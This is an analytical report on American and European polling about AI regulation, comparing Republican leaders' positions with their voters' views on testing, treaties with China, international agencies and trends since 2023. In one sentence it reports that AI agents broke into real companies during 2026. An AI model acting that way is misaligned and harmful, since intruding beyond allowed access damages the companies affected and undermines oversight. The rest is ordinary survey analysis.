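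Opponents of strict rules can also point to polls on how much American leadership matters. NetChoice, the technology trade association, headlined its 2025 poll with the 79% who called American technology companies key to the country's global leadership. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. But neither result shows what people would give up for leadership. According to the Los Angeles Times, most Republicans and most Democrats in the October AP-NORC poll rated keeping AI under human control as highly important, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competing with China that way.

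Most voters seem to want both AI safety and competition with China. In a Quinnipiac University poll published after Trump's September accord, 81% said safety should take priority over staying ahead in innovation, and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China. At least half must have given both answers. El Balad's Arabic-language news report on the poll, *86% of Americans Support Independent Safety Standards for AI Companies*, has no breakdown by party.

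People who make the China argument also assume that the United States is ahead. Only 17% of Republicans told Pew Research Center that the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI. Another 20% thought the two were level, 30% thought China was ahead, and the rest weren't sure. Someone who believes China is already ahead might dismiss the warning about losing the lead or take it as a reason to hurry, and pollsters who ask about "ceding the lead" can't tell which.

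### Agreements between governments

If China accepted the same rules, the objection about losing ground would mostly disappear. An American company that had to wait 30 days for a safety review would fall behind a Chinese competitor that could release a model immediately, but not one that also had to wait 30 days. A Republican who rejects American limits because of China could therefore support joint ones if he believed that China would comply.

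In the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI development. Distrust need not rule out an agreement. Ronald Reagan signed a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that let each side inspect the other's bases. Software is harder to inspect than missiles, though the data centers that train the largest models are difficult to hide. The project did not ask whether inspections would change respondents' views.

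Despite this distrust, 77% of the 750 Republican voters in ARI's May 2026 poll supported Trump's negotiating an AI agreement with China, while 9% opposed it and 14% were unsure. The wording probably raised support. Respondents read that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules", that terrorists would be unable to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that America would set the global standard. China would be unlikely to sign such an agreement, and the question did not mention any U.S. concessions. ARI's press release, by Rocco, omitted the claim that Trump could force China to agree and reported support for his "directly negotiating a set of rules on AI with China".

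A September 2026 poll worded the same idea much more favorably. YouGov interviewed 1,000 registered voters for ReThink Media and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Yu, in *A Contrast in Public Opinion*, a report for a Chinese-language news agency, writes that 85% wanted the United States to manage AI risks responsibly and cooperate with China to reduce them, rather than prioritize advancing AI as fast as possible. Democrats were clearly more supportive, but about three quarters of Republicans also backed cooperation. Among all voters, 82% supported common American and Chinese safety rules to make it harder to create or modify dangerous pathogens with new technology.

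About three quarters of Republicans supported an agreement whether the pollster described Trump imposing terms on China or the two countries working together, which suggests that the majority doesn't depend on tough language. However, both sponsors wanted this result, and both asked about AI alongside nuclear or biological weapons. The polls are good evidence that Republicans accept talking to China to prevent catastrophes, but weaker evidence that they support a treaty that would also restrict ordinary American AI products.

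Republicans are less supportive of working with other countries when a poll doesn't name a specific danger. In May 2026, Fox News asked voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. About 6 in 10 Republicans preferred to act independently, and about 6 in 10 Democrats preferred to coordinate. Independents split evenly, and voters overall favored coordination 51% to 49%.

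Many Republicans who want AI rules also want the United States to act alone. Since 77% put protecting the public ahead of innovation and about 60% preferred independence, at least about 37% of Republicans must have given both answers. Such a voter might support compulsory testing by an American agency but object to a treaty because he does not want the French or the Chinese to help design the test. An advocate who cites the 77% as support for a global agreement wrongly includes this voter.

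Answers also depend on which countries the question covers. In a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness, Gallup let people choose between working independently, with a smaller group of allies or with a larger one. Only 19% of Republicans wanted the United States to work independently, while 30% preferred the larger group, compared with 58% of Democrats. The word "allies" probably explains much of the difference from Fox News, since "other countries" could include China. Gallup also seems to have asked about developing AI together, which gives up less control than regulating it together. Even so, its results suggest that Republicans would accept rules agreed with a few close allies more readily than rules agreed with the whole world.

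A country can act independently and still be engaged in the world. In the Reagan Institute's summer survey (2026), 61% of Americans thought it better for the United States to be more engaged in international events and take the lead, and Republicans had become more likely than Democrats to think so. People can also want America both to lead and to coordinate with other countries. Adults aged 65 and over were the most likely to tell Pew Research Center that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important (56%, against 26% of those under 30). In the Fox News poll, voters aged 65 and over also favoured coordination on AI regulation, by 54% to 45%, while those under 30 were split.

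A treaty with China would get a less friendly reception than one with allies. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, drawing on 50 years of surveys, found that Republicans increasingly oppose friendly cooperation with China, according to The Star's *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens* (2026). The gap between the parties' feelings towards China had reached 16 points, the largest in that period. Republicans who dislike cooperation in general could still support an agreement against a shared danger, but its opponents would try to make the debate about China instead of the danger.

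Trump's position on international agreements is harder to compare with his voters' than his position on compulsory tests. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up the channel in September 2026. It lets the two governments talk but doesn't limit what either country's companies may build. Republican voters support talks, and Trump has started some. He would clearly be at odds with them only if he refused a specific agreement that most of them wanted, or signed one that they thought conceded too much.

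### International bodies

An international AI agency would go further than an agreement between governments, because it could have its own inspectors and rule against the United States. The University of Maryland has nevertheless found that large majorities of Republicans support such agencies. In its 2024 survey, 71% of Republicans favoured an international agency to monitor and regulate large-scale AI projects.

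In the 2025 survey, the researchers asked about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can use AI to fire on targets without human control, with an international agency to enforce the ban. CISSM reports that 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported it. The American government has opposed a ban and has been developing such weapons. Before answering, respondents read arguments against the treaty, including that restraint by the United States and its allies could give the upper hand to enemies who use these weapons. Between 60% and 64% of all respondents found these arguments convincing, but most still favoured the treaty.

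That is close to the leaders' argument about China, applied to weapons, and three quarters of Republicans supported the ban after reading it. This result is the best polling evidence that Republicans would accept international enforcement. But machines that kill without human control are easy to oppose, and a voter who would ban them might see no reason for an international agency to inspect a chatbot company. Overall support for the treaty fell from 81% in 2024 to 74%, though the two surveys drew their samples differently.

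In spring 2025 researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most popular answer was "none of the above", according to *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). Among those who chose some form of management or oversight, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies.

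The researchers then estimated how each attitude, rated from 1 to 10, changed the odds of choosing an option over "none of the above", holding age, sex, income and the other attitudes constant. With each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring AI, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by about 23% (coefficient 0.208; e^0.208 ≈ 1.23). Worry about Chinese leadership in AI had no clear effect on that choice, but each extra point of worry raised the odds of choosing the American government by about 14%. The estimated odds of choosing the American government were about 3.4 times as high for people who rated their worry 10 as for those who rated it 1.

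People who mainly want AI monitored lean towards international management, while people who mainly fear China lean towards American control. Many Republicans want monitoring and fear China, which may be why their answers about international rules vary so much with the wording. This is an inference, because Sargent and colleagues did not include party in their model. Their question was also about who should run advanced AI systems, not who should regulate them.

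Respondents in Maryland were judging an international agency that doesn't exist, so they could imagine one they liked. Americans who favour such an agency might feel differently if its inspectors, one of them Chinese, asked to see a data center in Texas. The 71% who supported an agency in 2024 probably include many Republicans who would object to that visit. Nationalist voters in Europe already have a real regulator to judge, and only 43% of AfD supporters trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively.

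## Whether leaders and voters have moved closer since 2023

The gap can narrow if leaders accept more AI rules or if their voters come to want fewer. Changes in leaders' positions are fairly easy to date. The only sound evidence of a change in voters' views is a question that the same pollster has asked more than once in the same words, and most of the polls described so far don't include one.

### Why different polls do not add up to a trend

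Three pollsters asked Americans about AI regulation in early 2026. In a Vanderbilt University poll, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 59% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's poll, 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said it had done too little. Support for regulation was therefore 5 points higher among Republicans than Democrats in the Vanderbilt poll, but 29 and 24 points lower in the other two.

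The results probably differ partly because Vanderbilt asked whether people wanted regulation, while the other two polls asked them to judge what the government had done. In March 2026 that meant judging Trump's government. Democrats who dislike him have a reason to answer "too little" whatever they think about AI, and loyal Republicans have a reason to defend his government's record.

How polls handle undecided people matters as much. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 39% of adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were unsure or didn't answer. An October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post had almost no undecided respondents, and 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say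 AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Comparing the two polls directly would show an apparent 18-point rise in negative views within a few weeks.

The Center Square, a news service, reported in June that 45% of registered voters thought there was too little AI regulation, while Annenberg found that 68% of adults thought so that summer. About 19% of The Center Square's respondents chose none of the three main answers, compared with 1% of Annenberg's. Excluding those respondents narrows the gap from 23 points to about 14, so the two polls still aren't comparable.

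The Reuters/Ipsos polls of August 2025 and October 2026 do not establish a trend in Republican support for AI regulation, although the same firm ran both and both have party figures. In the first, published by Ipsos (2025), 69% of Republicans agreed that the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, 62% agreed that it should do so to ensure economic stability, and 67% opposed "placing fewer restrictions" on AI. In the second, 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats supported stricter regulation, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The 2026 Republican figure is between one and eight points lower than the 2025 figures, but the polls asked different questions. A person can want AI regulated and still not want stricter rules. The 2025 figures also cover all adults, while the 2026 figures cover registered voters.

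### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Annenberg's question is the most useful one on regulation because it has results by party for two waves. Annenberg used the same wording both times, asking whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

| Annenberg respondents | Too little, Feb–Mar 2026 | Too little, Jun–Jul 2026 | Too much, Feb–Mar 2026 | Too much, Jun–Jul 2026 |
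|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 53% | 58% | 7% | 9% |
| Independents | 61% | 61% | 8% | 10% |
| Democrats | 77% | 80% | 9% | 8% |
| All adults | 65% | 68% | 8% | 8% |

The five-point rise among Republicans could easily be due to chance. Each wave included just over 500 of them, and weighting adds error, so two separate samples of this size would have to differ by about 8 points for the change to be statistically significant. Annenberg mostly interviewed the same people twice, which reduces random differences and probably lowers that threshold to about 6 points. Among all adults, the rise was 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the average change was 3.4 points, and its interval also just included zero.

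The figures still lean against the view that leaders and voters have moved closer. Trump signed his voluntary testing order on 2 June, two weeks before the second wave began. If Republicans had felt that he was moving towards their position, the share who thought the government had done "about the right amount" should have risen, but it fell from 38% to 31%. Most of them had probably never heard of the order. Few Republicans share their leaders' complaint that AI is over-regulated. In the same table, the share saying "too much" stayed below 10%.

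The survey could detect changes in opinion. Between the same two waves, the share of adults who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%, and the share among Republicans rose from 39% to 54%. Both increases are too large to be due to chance.

Annenberg's subgroup figures also depend on how respondents are sorted into parties. In its May report on the spring survey, 72% of independents said "too little". The August report sorted the same respondents differently, and the figure was 61%. The Republican figure stayed at 53%. The apparent fall among independents between the two reports came from the change in sorting.

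The share of adults who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to the trend tables of Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The later survey has a margin of error of 3.3 points and the earlier one presumably has a similar margin, so the five-point rise is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce. The trend tables give only totals, so the rise could have come entirely from Democrats.

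Opinion of AI itself changed more over the same eleven months. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. In September 2026, after the summer's security incidents, the share expecting more harm than good was 53%, which Quinnipiac University Poll described as little changed.

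Reuters and Ipsos also found little change in the share of voters who say AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. In October 2026, 62% of registered voters said this. The published 2025 figure is 58%, but it covers all adults, and Reuters reported roughly the same share of voters in both polls. AI agents broke into real companies during that year, but this seems to have changed very few people's views, perhaps because most had already made up their minds.

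Very little of this reaches back to 2023. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) has a figure close to the later ones, but its report paraphrases the question as a threat to "civilization", and the wording may not match. RMG Research has asked registered voters since June 2023 whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. Napolitan News Service (2026) gives three readings:

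| Date | Good for America | Bad for America |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 35% | 34% |
| July 2025 | 48% | 28% |
| March 2026 | 39% | 39% |

Opinion warmed a good deal and then cooled again, so the first and last readings alone would suggest no change. Answers to Quinnipiac's question on whether AI might make people's own jobs obsolete followed a similar pattern. Among employed Americans, 24% were concerned in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026, though the first two figures are too close to tell apart. Neither question measures support for regulation, since a voter can dislike AI without wanting a law about it.

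The University of Maryland's question on government tests is the only one with results by party for both 2024 and 2025, but it can't show a trend because the researchers changed how they recruited people.

### Whether the parties are drifting apart

In October 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked adults about the speed of AI development. Overall, 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Scripps News reports that about three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. A single poll can't show whether this gap has grown.

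Democrats and Republicans have probably drifted somewhat apart on AI in general since 2025. In August 2025, Ipsos asked whether AI was "bad for humanity", and 49% of each party agreed while 33% disagreed. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. The questions differed, and the first had a "don't know" option that 18% of each party chose, but the undecided alone can't easily explain the change. For the gap to have existed all along, undecided Democrats in 2025 would have had to lean heavily towards "bad" and undecided Republicans almost entirely towards "good".

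There is less sign of it on regulation.

| Pollster and date | What respondents said | Republicans | Democrats | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, August 2025 | Government should regulate AI for public safety | 69% | 78% | 9 points |
| Annenberg, Feb–Mar 2026 | Government has done too little | 53% | 77% | 24 |
| Vanderbilt, March 2026 | Favour regulating AI | 61% | 56% | −5 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Government is not doing enough | 59% | 88% | 29 |
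| Annenberg, Jun–Jul 2026 | Government has done too little | 58% | 80% | 22 |
| Ipsos, October 2026 | Support stricter regulation | 61% | 80% | 19 |

Only the two Annenberg rows can be compared, and the Democratic lead barely changed between them, from 24 points to 22. The leads are widest on questions that asked respondents to judge the government's record. That fits the idea that these questions partly measure approval of Trump, so a widening gap on them after January 2025 wouldn't prove that Republicans had lost interest in AI rules.

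University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) compared a new national survey with their 2022 one, found similar trends, and concluded that AI is "not a polarized issue", although Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

Annenberg's figures show no sign of Republicans following Trump, but they cover only four months. Trump had already been president for a year when the first wave began, so any Republicans who were going to follow him may already have done so. A firmer answer would need a larger sample. Ipsos (2026) reports a margin of error of 2.6 points for Republicans in a June poll of 4,531 adults. If Ipsos repeated its 2025 public-safety question in a poll of that size, it could detect a shift of about 4 points.

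### What the leaders did in the meantime

The table lists Trump's and congressional Republicans' main actions on AI rules alongside the results of repeated poll questions. The figures cover all adults or all voters unless labeled as Republican.

| Period | Leaders' moves | Repeated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's order (July 2024) | AI good for America 35%, bad 34% (June 2023) |
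| January–July 2025 | Trump repeals the order; the House votes to block state AI laws for ten years and the Senate refuses | Government not doing enough: 69% (April). AI good 48%, bad 28% (July) |
| August–December 2025 | Trump orders officials to work against state AI laws (December) | AI may risk humankind's future: 58% of adults (August) |
| January–May 2026 | White House opposes Utah's safety bill, then considers formal vetting of new models | Government not doing enough: 74%. AI good 39%, bad 39%. Republicans saying "too little": 53% |
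| June–July 2026 | Trump signs an order for voluntary testing (2 June) | Republicans saying "too little": 58% |
| September–October 2026 | Trump signs a voluntary accord that includes outside audits | AI may risk humankind's future: 62% of voters, about the same as in 2025 |

Republican leaders have changed direction on AI regulation, while their voters' views on rules have barely moved. From mid-2024 to the end of 2025, every change in the leaders' positions took them further from what most of their voters told pollsters. Since June 2026, Trump has accepted government testing and then independent audits, provided both are voluntary. This has somewhat narrowed the gap on testing, which was widest in 2025. It is harder to say why he moved, because Anthropic's Mythos model arrived just before the first change and the Hugging Face break-in came before the second. Those events could explain both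 changes, even if public opinion had no effect.

Trump's stated position on AI is closer to that of Republican voters who want binding federal rules than it was in January 2025, but federal policy is further from what they want than it was before his second term. In 2024 companies training the largest models had to send their safety test results to the Commerce Department, a duty they no longer had in October 2026. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", which makes it doubtful that he has changed his mind about the danger.

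The gap has not narrowed on other subjects. The administration was still pressing for preemption in the summer of 2026. The gap on data centers has grown because voters moved. Republican opposition to the centers rose by 15 points in four months, while Trump kept defending them. Many Republican candidates moved toward the voters' position before November.

Among European populist leaders, Giorgia Meloni has moved furthest towards regulation. She opposed binding duties on the largest models and accepted the AI Act only after losing that argument in the negotiations. The AfD has made no comparable move, and Reform UK has no position on AI regulation. Each survey with figures for these parties' voters was conducted only once, so the surveys can't show whether those voters' views have changed.

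Republican voters may not see the gap between themselves and their leaders as pollsters measure it. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, which began the day after Trump signed the accord, a third of Republicans said his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all. Since 61% supported stricter regulation, at least 28% of Republicans must want stricter rules without saying that the administration takes the risks too lightly.

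## Why leaders and voters still differ

Republican politicians often vote against what most of their constituents want, on many subjects besides AI. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, cite an estimate that from 2008 to 2016 House Republicans sided with the majority of their constituents on 52% of the votes that a large national survey asked about, compared with 69% for House Democrats. The gap on AI rules therefore isn't unusual in itself, but that doesn't explain why Republican leaders oppose binding rules that most of their voters want, or why those voters let them.

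### AI and the Republican dislike of regulation

Opposing business regulation is normally a safe position for a Republican, but AI looks like an exception in *National AI Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,257 likely voters by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that opposed preemption. On 24 and 25 November 2025, the group asked whether people worried more that the US government would regulate AI too much or not enough, then asked the same about business in general.

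| What people worried about more | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough regulation of AI | 62% | 71% | 71% | 68% |
| Too much regulation of AI | 24% | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| Not enough regulation of business | 25% | 47% | 65% | 44% |
| Too much regulation of business | 61% | 43% | 27% | 45% |

Republicans' answers almost reversed between the question about regulating AI and the one about regulating business, while Democrats' answers barely changed. At least 23% of Republicans must have worried about both too little regulation of AI and too much regulation of business.

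The questionnaire lists "not enough" first for AI and "too much" first for business, so someone who ticked the first answer both times without reading would have produced the same reversal. But most people were clearly reading, since 71% of Democrats chose the first answer on AI and 65% chose the second on business. Even if one Republican in ten had ticked the first answer without reading, the others would still have worried more about too little AI regulation than too much, by 58% to 27%, and more about too much business regulation than too little, by 57% to 28%.

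The question was also about what people feared the government would do, not which laws they wanted. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center let people say that the government had done about the right amount on AI, Republicans still chose "too little" far more often than "too much".

Distrust of AI companies may explain part of the difference. In the Demand Progress survey, 58% of Republicans did not trust AI companies to give safety enough priority, while 18% did, and 74% thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Republican voters may associate "business" with local employers but AI with a few very rich firms in California.

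The purpose of the rules probably matters too. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) asked 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans which goals should guide adjustments to what AI systems produce. Accuracy and safety had the most support in both countries. Americans' political ideology mattered more to their answers when the goal was to portray society as it ought to be. The survey was about chatbot answers, not laws, but the result fits the position of Republicans who want tests for dangerous abilities and distrust tests for bias.

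AI rules may be popular because they have so far placed little burden on ordinary people. Hardly any Republicans have dealt with an AI regulator the way many have dealt with a building inspector or a tax form. If an AI law delayed a product they wanted or raised the price of one they used, they might come to see AI rules much as they see other rules.

Republican politicians seem to apply more of their usual dislike of regulation to AI than Republican voters do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, found that Republican officials were less supportive than Democrats of hiring audits, rules on AI in sentencing, taxes on companies that use robots, and rules to make AI systems safe and fair. Most of the Republican officials had still come to support some government oversight by 2023.

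### Politicians who misjudge their voters

A politician who guessed Republican opinion on AI from Republican opinion on business would expect about 61% of Republicans to fear too much regulation of AI. The figure in the November survey was 24%, and politicians do make errors as large as that gap of about 37 points.

In October 2014 Broockman and Skovron surveyed about 1,800 state legislators and candidates. They asked each one what percentage of their district's residents would agree with statements on subjects such as guns and immigration. A national survey of 56,200 people had used almost the same wording, so the researchers could compare the guesses with actual opinion.

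| Policy | Support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Abortion always legal as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Letting police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

Politicians of both parties consistently overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans more so than Democrats. The pattern held for sitting legislators and for candidates in very close districts, so it did not come only from candidates with little chance of winning and little contact with voters.

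Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians hear from an unrepresentative set of people. In 2008 Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion, and they were especially likely to do so if the member was also a Republican. Politicians misjudged public opinion most on gun background checks, where conservative opponents were among the best organised.

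This account fits the 2026 campaign fairly well. Residents who object to a data center fill town meetings, so a Republican candidate soon sees his own supporters among them, but very few people call their representative about pre-release testing. By November, many Republican candidates had backed away from unrestricted data-center construction, while mandatory testing hardly came up in the campaign.

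The error isn't confined to Americans. In *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, Pilet and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and a majority thought voters were more conservative than they are. The sample included members of the radical right, from Belgium's Vlaams Belang and the Swiss People's Party, according to the researchers' summary in The Conversation, *Politicians believe voters to be more conservative than they really are*. The questions included pensions, workers' rights, euthanasia and immigration, but not AI.

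Other researchers think the error has a simpler source. In the Niskanen Center interview *Elites misperceive the public*, one of them describes a large "false consensus effect", in which members of an elite assume that the public shares their views, whatever those are. Both accounts imply that a Republican who dislikes AI rules should underestimate public support for them. A Democrat who favours the rules should also underestimate support if politicians in general overestimate conservatism, but should overestimate it if he projects his own opinion. A survey of legislators could settle this, but nobody seems to have asked them to estimate their constituents' views on AI.

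Misjudging voters is a much less convincing explanation for Trump's position. A state legislator may never see a poll of his own district, but a president has plenty of polling. ARI published a poll of Republican voters in May 2026, while Trump was still deciding on the testing order. Broockman and Skovron also asked politicians about opinion across their whole district, so their figures don't show how well Republican politicians know their own party's voters.

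Some of the measured error may also come from the survey method. When researchers in Canada let local politicians draw the full distribution of opinion in their town instead of naming a single average, their overestimate of residents' conservatism fell by half.

### Industry money

If donations and lobbying account for the gap, leaders should side with AI companies on the issues the companies care about most, and give way to voters only where the companies do. Trump's record on testing fits this closely. He dropped the first version of his order after calls from leading technology investors and executives, and the audits he endorsed in September were ones the companies had agreed to. The industry was also paying for political influence, through the Leading the Future network and Greg Brockman's donation to MAGA Inc.

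The money in 2026 came from more than one side, though. Almost all of the $173 million of advertising about data centers opposed them, yet Trump went on defending them, so spending alone did not decide his position. But donations can influence politicians more directly than advertising, because a large donor can call the White House the night before a signing, while an advertisement reaches voters who may soon forget it.

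Trump does not simply do what AI executives ask. When some of them called for a slower pace in September, he disagreed. A leader may also favour the industry without taking its money, because he wants its investment. That more naturally explains why the German, French and Italian governments opposed binding duties on the largest models in 2023.

Many voters are already suspicious of Big Tech's influence on AI policy. In its December 2025 poll, Tech Oversight Project asked 1,800 registered voters who benefits most when the president makes AI policy. 49% chose "Big Tech" and 7% chose ordinary consumers and families. An earlier question asked whether the administration was too close to these companies, which probably raised the Big Tech figure. But Demand Progress also found that three quarters of Republicans thought the companies were too influential.

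Such suspicion could matter a lot to a leader who wants to change his voters' minds. In three survey experiments, political scientists found that people followed their party's position significantly less when they learned that lobbyists and donors had influenced it, though they still thought their party's arguments were better than the other side's. Industry money may therefore help companies persuade Republican leaders while making it harder for those leaders to persuade Republican voters.

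### The low cost of ignoring voters

Leaders can ignore a preference that doesn't decide votes. If that is why they still differ from their voters on AI, they would give way first on the parts of AI policy that voters feel strongly about. The two AI issues of the 2026 campaign support this. Republican candidates changed their positions on data centers, which 23% of voters in the CNN poll called crucial, but mostly kept their positions on AI safety rules.

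Most pollsters ask voters what they want but not what they would do about it. Demand Progress asked both questions about federal preemption of state laws on AI. Republicans thought, by 47% to 41%, that states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. The group then asked whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported a bill to block such laws.

| Effect of supporting a bill to block state AI laws | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
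|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to vote for the member | 35% | 25% | 28% |
| Less likely | 40% | 49% | 47% |
| Not sure | 25% | 25% | 24% |

For a Republican in a safe seat, the penalty is 5 points among his own voters, about what chance could produce in a sample this size. He would lose more among independents, so a Republican in a close district has more reason to worry. These figures overstate the danger, because it is easier to tell a pollster you would punish a politician than to do it.

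The same survey shows how easily party loyalty can cancel the penalty. Asked whom they would blame if the preemption dispute delayed the annual defence bill, 64% of Republicans said the Democrats and 16% said their own party. A Republican who mildly disagreed with her congressman about state AI laws would probably have sided with him once the argument became a fight with Democrats over the defence bill.

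Low salience also helps to explain Reform UK's silence on AI rules, but not why a leader would choose the unpopular side. If Trump would lose hardly any votes by either supporting or opposing compulsory testing, he must have some other reason for opposing it, such as his fear of losing to China, the advice of people like Sacks, or the wish to undo what Biden did.

Salience is an even weaker explanation for his change of position on testing. No poll shows that voters were more likely to treat AI as a deciding issue in June 2026, when he signed the voluntary order, than in January 2025. The security scares of 2026 are a more likely cause.

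### Confidence in Trump's government

Republicans may want AI rules but not worry much about their absence because they trust the people in charge. Fox News (2026) asked 1,005 registered voters between 23 and 26 January how much confidence they had in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Overall, 63% had little or none, and 36% had some or a great deal. More than half were confident mainly among MAGA supporters (57%), Republican men (55%) and people who called themselves very conservative (52%).

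Respondents probably had Trump in mind, though the question did not name him. A month earlier, Tech Oversight Project had asked about trust in "the Trump Administration" to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and 36% again had a great deal or a fair amount. Fox News describes the overall lack of confidence as largely consistent since 2023, when Biden was president. If so, Republicans probably became more confident as Democrats became less so. This is an inference, because Fox News published no party figures for 2023 alongside the new ones.

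Trust of this kind would produce the pattern in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, where many Republicans wanted stricter regulation but didn't fault the administration. Voters who trust Trump to act when necessary have no reason to be angry that he hasn't acted yet.

Trust in Trump's judgment would not explain why most Republicans in ARI's May poll wanted to bind the companies by law. People content to leave AI to him should be satisfied with a voluntary system that he supervises. Republicans' confidence in him is also weak. Fox News gave no figure for all Republicans, but the groups it listed as confident suggest that the party as a whole was near an even split. For a subgroup of 300, the margin of error on 57% would be almost 6 points.

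Confidence in a particular president ends when he leaves office. Under a Democratic president, Republicans might want stronger laws because they no longer trust the White House's discretion, or weaker ones because they no longer trust the regulator. Most AfD supporters already don't trust the EU as a regulator of AI, but about half of the party's voters still want effective regulation.

### Whether voters follow their leaders

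Voters could also close the gap by adopting their leaders' opinions, a process called cue-taking. Much of the evidence that they do this comes from other issues, and it is strong enough that the persistence of the gap on AI needs explaining.

Suppose opponents of AI rules are more likely to support Trump after a campaign full of arguments about AI than they were before it. Political scientists used to read such a pattern as priming, meaning that the campaign had made voters give the issue more weight when they judged the candidates. But the same pattern would appear if people who already liked Trump had learned during the campaign that he opposed the rules and changed their own minds to match. Separating the two explanations takes repeated interviews with the same people rather than a single poll, because the interviews show what each person thought before the campaign began.

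Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, used interviews of this kind to re-examine four cases that earlier researchers had attributed to priming, and found little sign of it. Campaigns had mostly taught people where their party or candidate stood, and many then adopted that position.

An experiment can test a leader's influence more directly, but most leaders are too consistent for this to work. If a Republican president always takes the conservative side, a voter who agrees with him might be following him or might simply be conservative. Trump had taken both sides of many issues, so Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could use his actual statements to tell some people that he held a liberal position and others that he held a conservative one. Many moved towards whichever position they had read. The most likely to move were people who knew little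 about politics, strong Republicans, Trump supporters and self-described conservatives. The effect on conservatives is surprising, because committed conservatives should resist a liberal policy whoever supports it.

Their second study, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (Barber and Pope, 2023), is more relevant to AI because it measured how much people cared about each issue. A few weeks before the November 2018 election, 978 Americans rated how much they cared about 20 issues. After the election, the researchers asked them whether they supported a policy on each issue. They randomly varied whether a question left out Trump, attributed a liberal position to him or attributed a conservative one to him. They scored support for the liberal side as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0, and compared the average scores.

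| Republicans' average shift after reading Trump's position | Care "not at all" about the issue | Care "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Trump takes the liberal side | 0.32 towards it | 0.22 towards it |
| Trump takes the conservative side | 0.06 towards it (could be chance) | 0.18 towards it |

A shift of 0.32 is equivalent to 16 in every 100 Republicans changing from opposing a policy to supporting it, or 32 moving from "don't know" to support. Caring about an issue made Republicans harder to move left and easier to move right. The margins of error for people who cared a lot and people who cared little overlap, so the size of that difference is uncertain. The finding that Trump's position moved Republicans is firmer, because it appeared in both studies.

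#### What this implies for AI

These results allow a rough estimate of how far Trump could move Republican opinion by campaigning openly against AI rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, Republicans preferred required government review to voluntary review by 38 points, or 0.38 on Barber and Pope's scale. Subtracting the smallest shift in their table leaves a lead of 32 points, and subtracting the largest leaves 6. Required review would stay ahead on all four estimates, though the largest shift could be an underestimate.

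Which estimate applies depends on whether opposing AI rules counts as the conservative position. Opposing business regulation clearly does. But 62% of Republicans worry about too little regulation of AI, so Trump would be asking many of them to change their position. That is closer to the cases in which he took a liberal position. Republicans moved further in those cases, perhaps because more of them disagreed with him at first.

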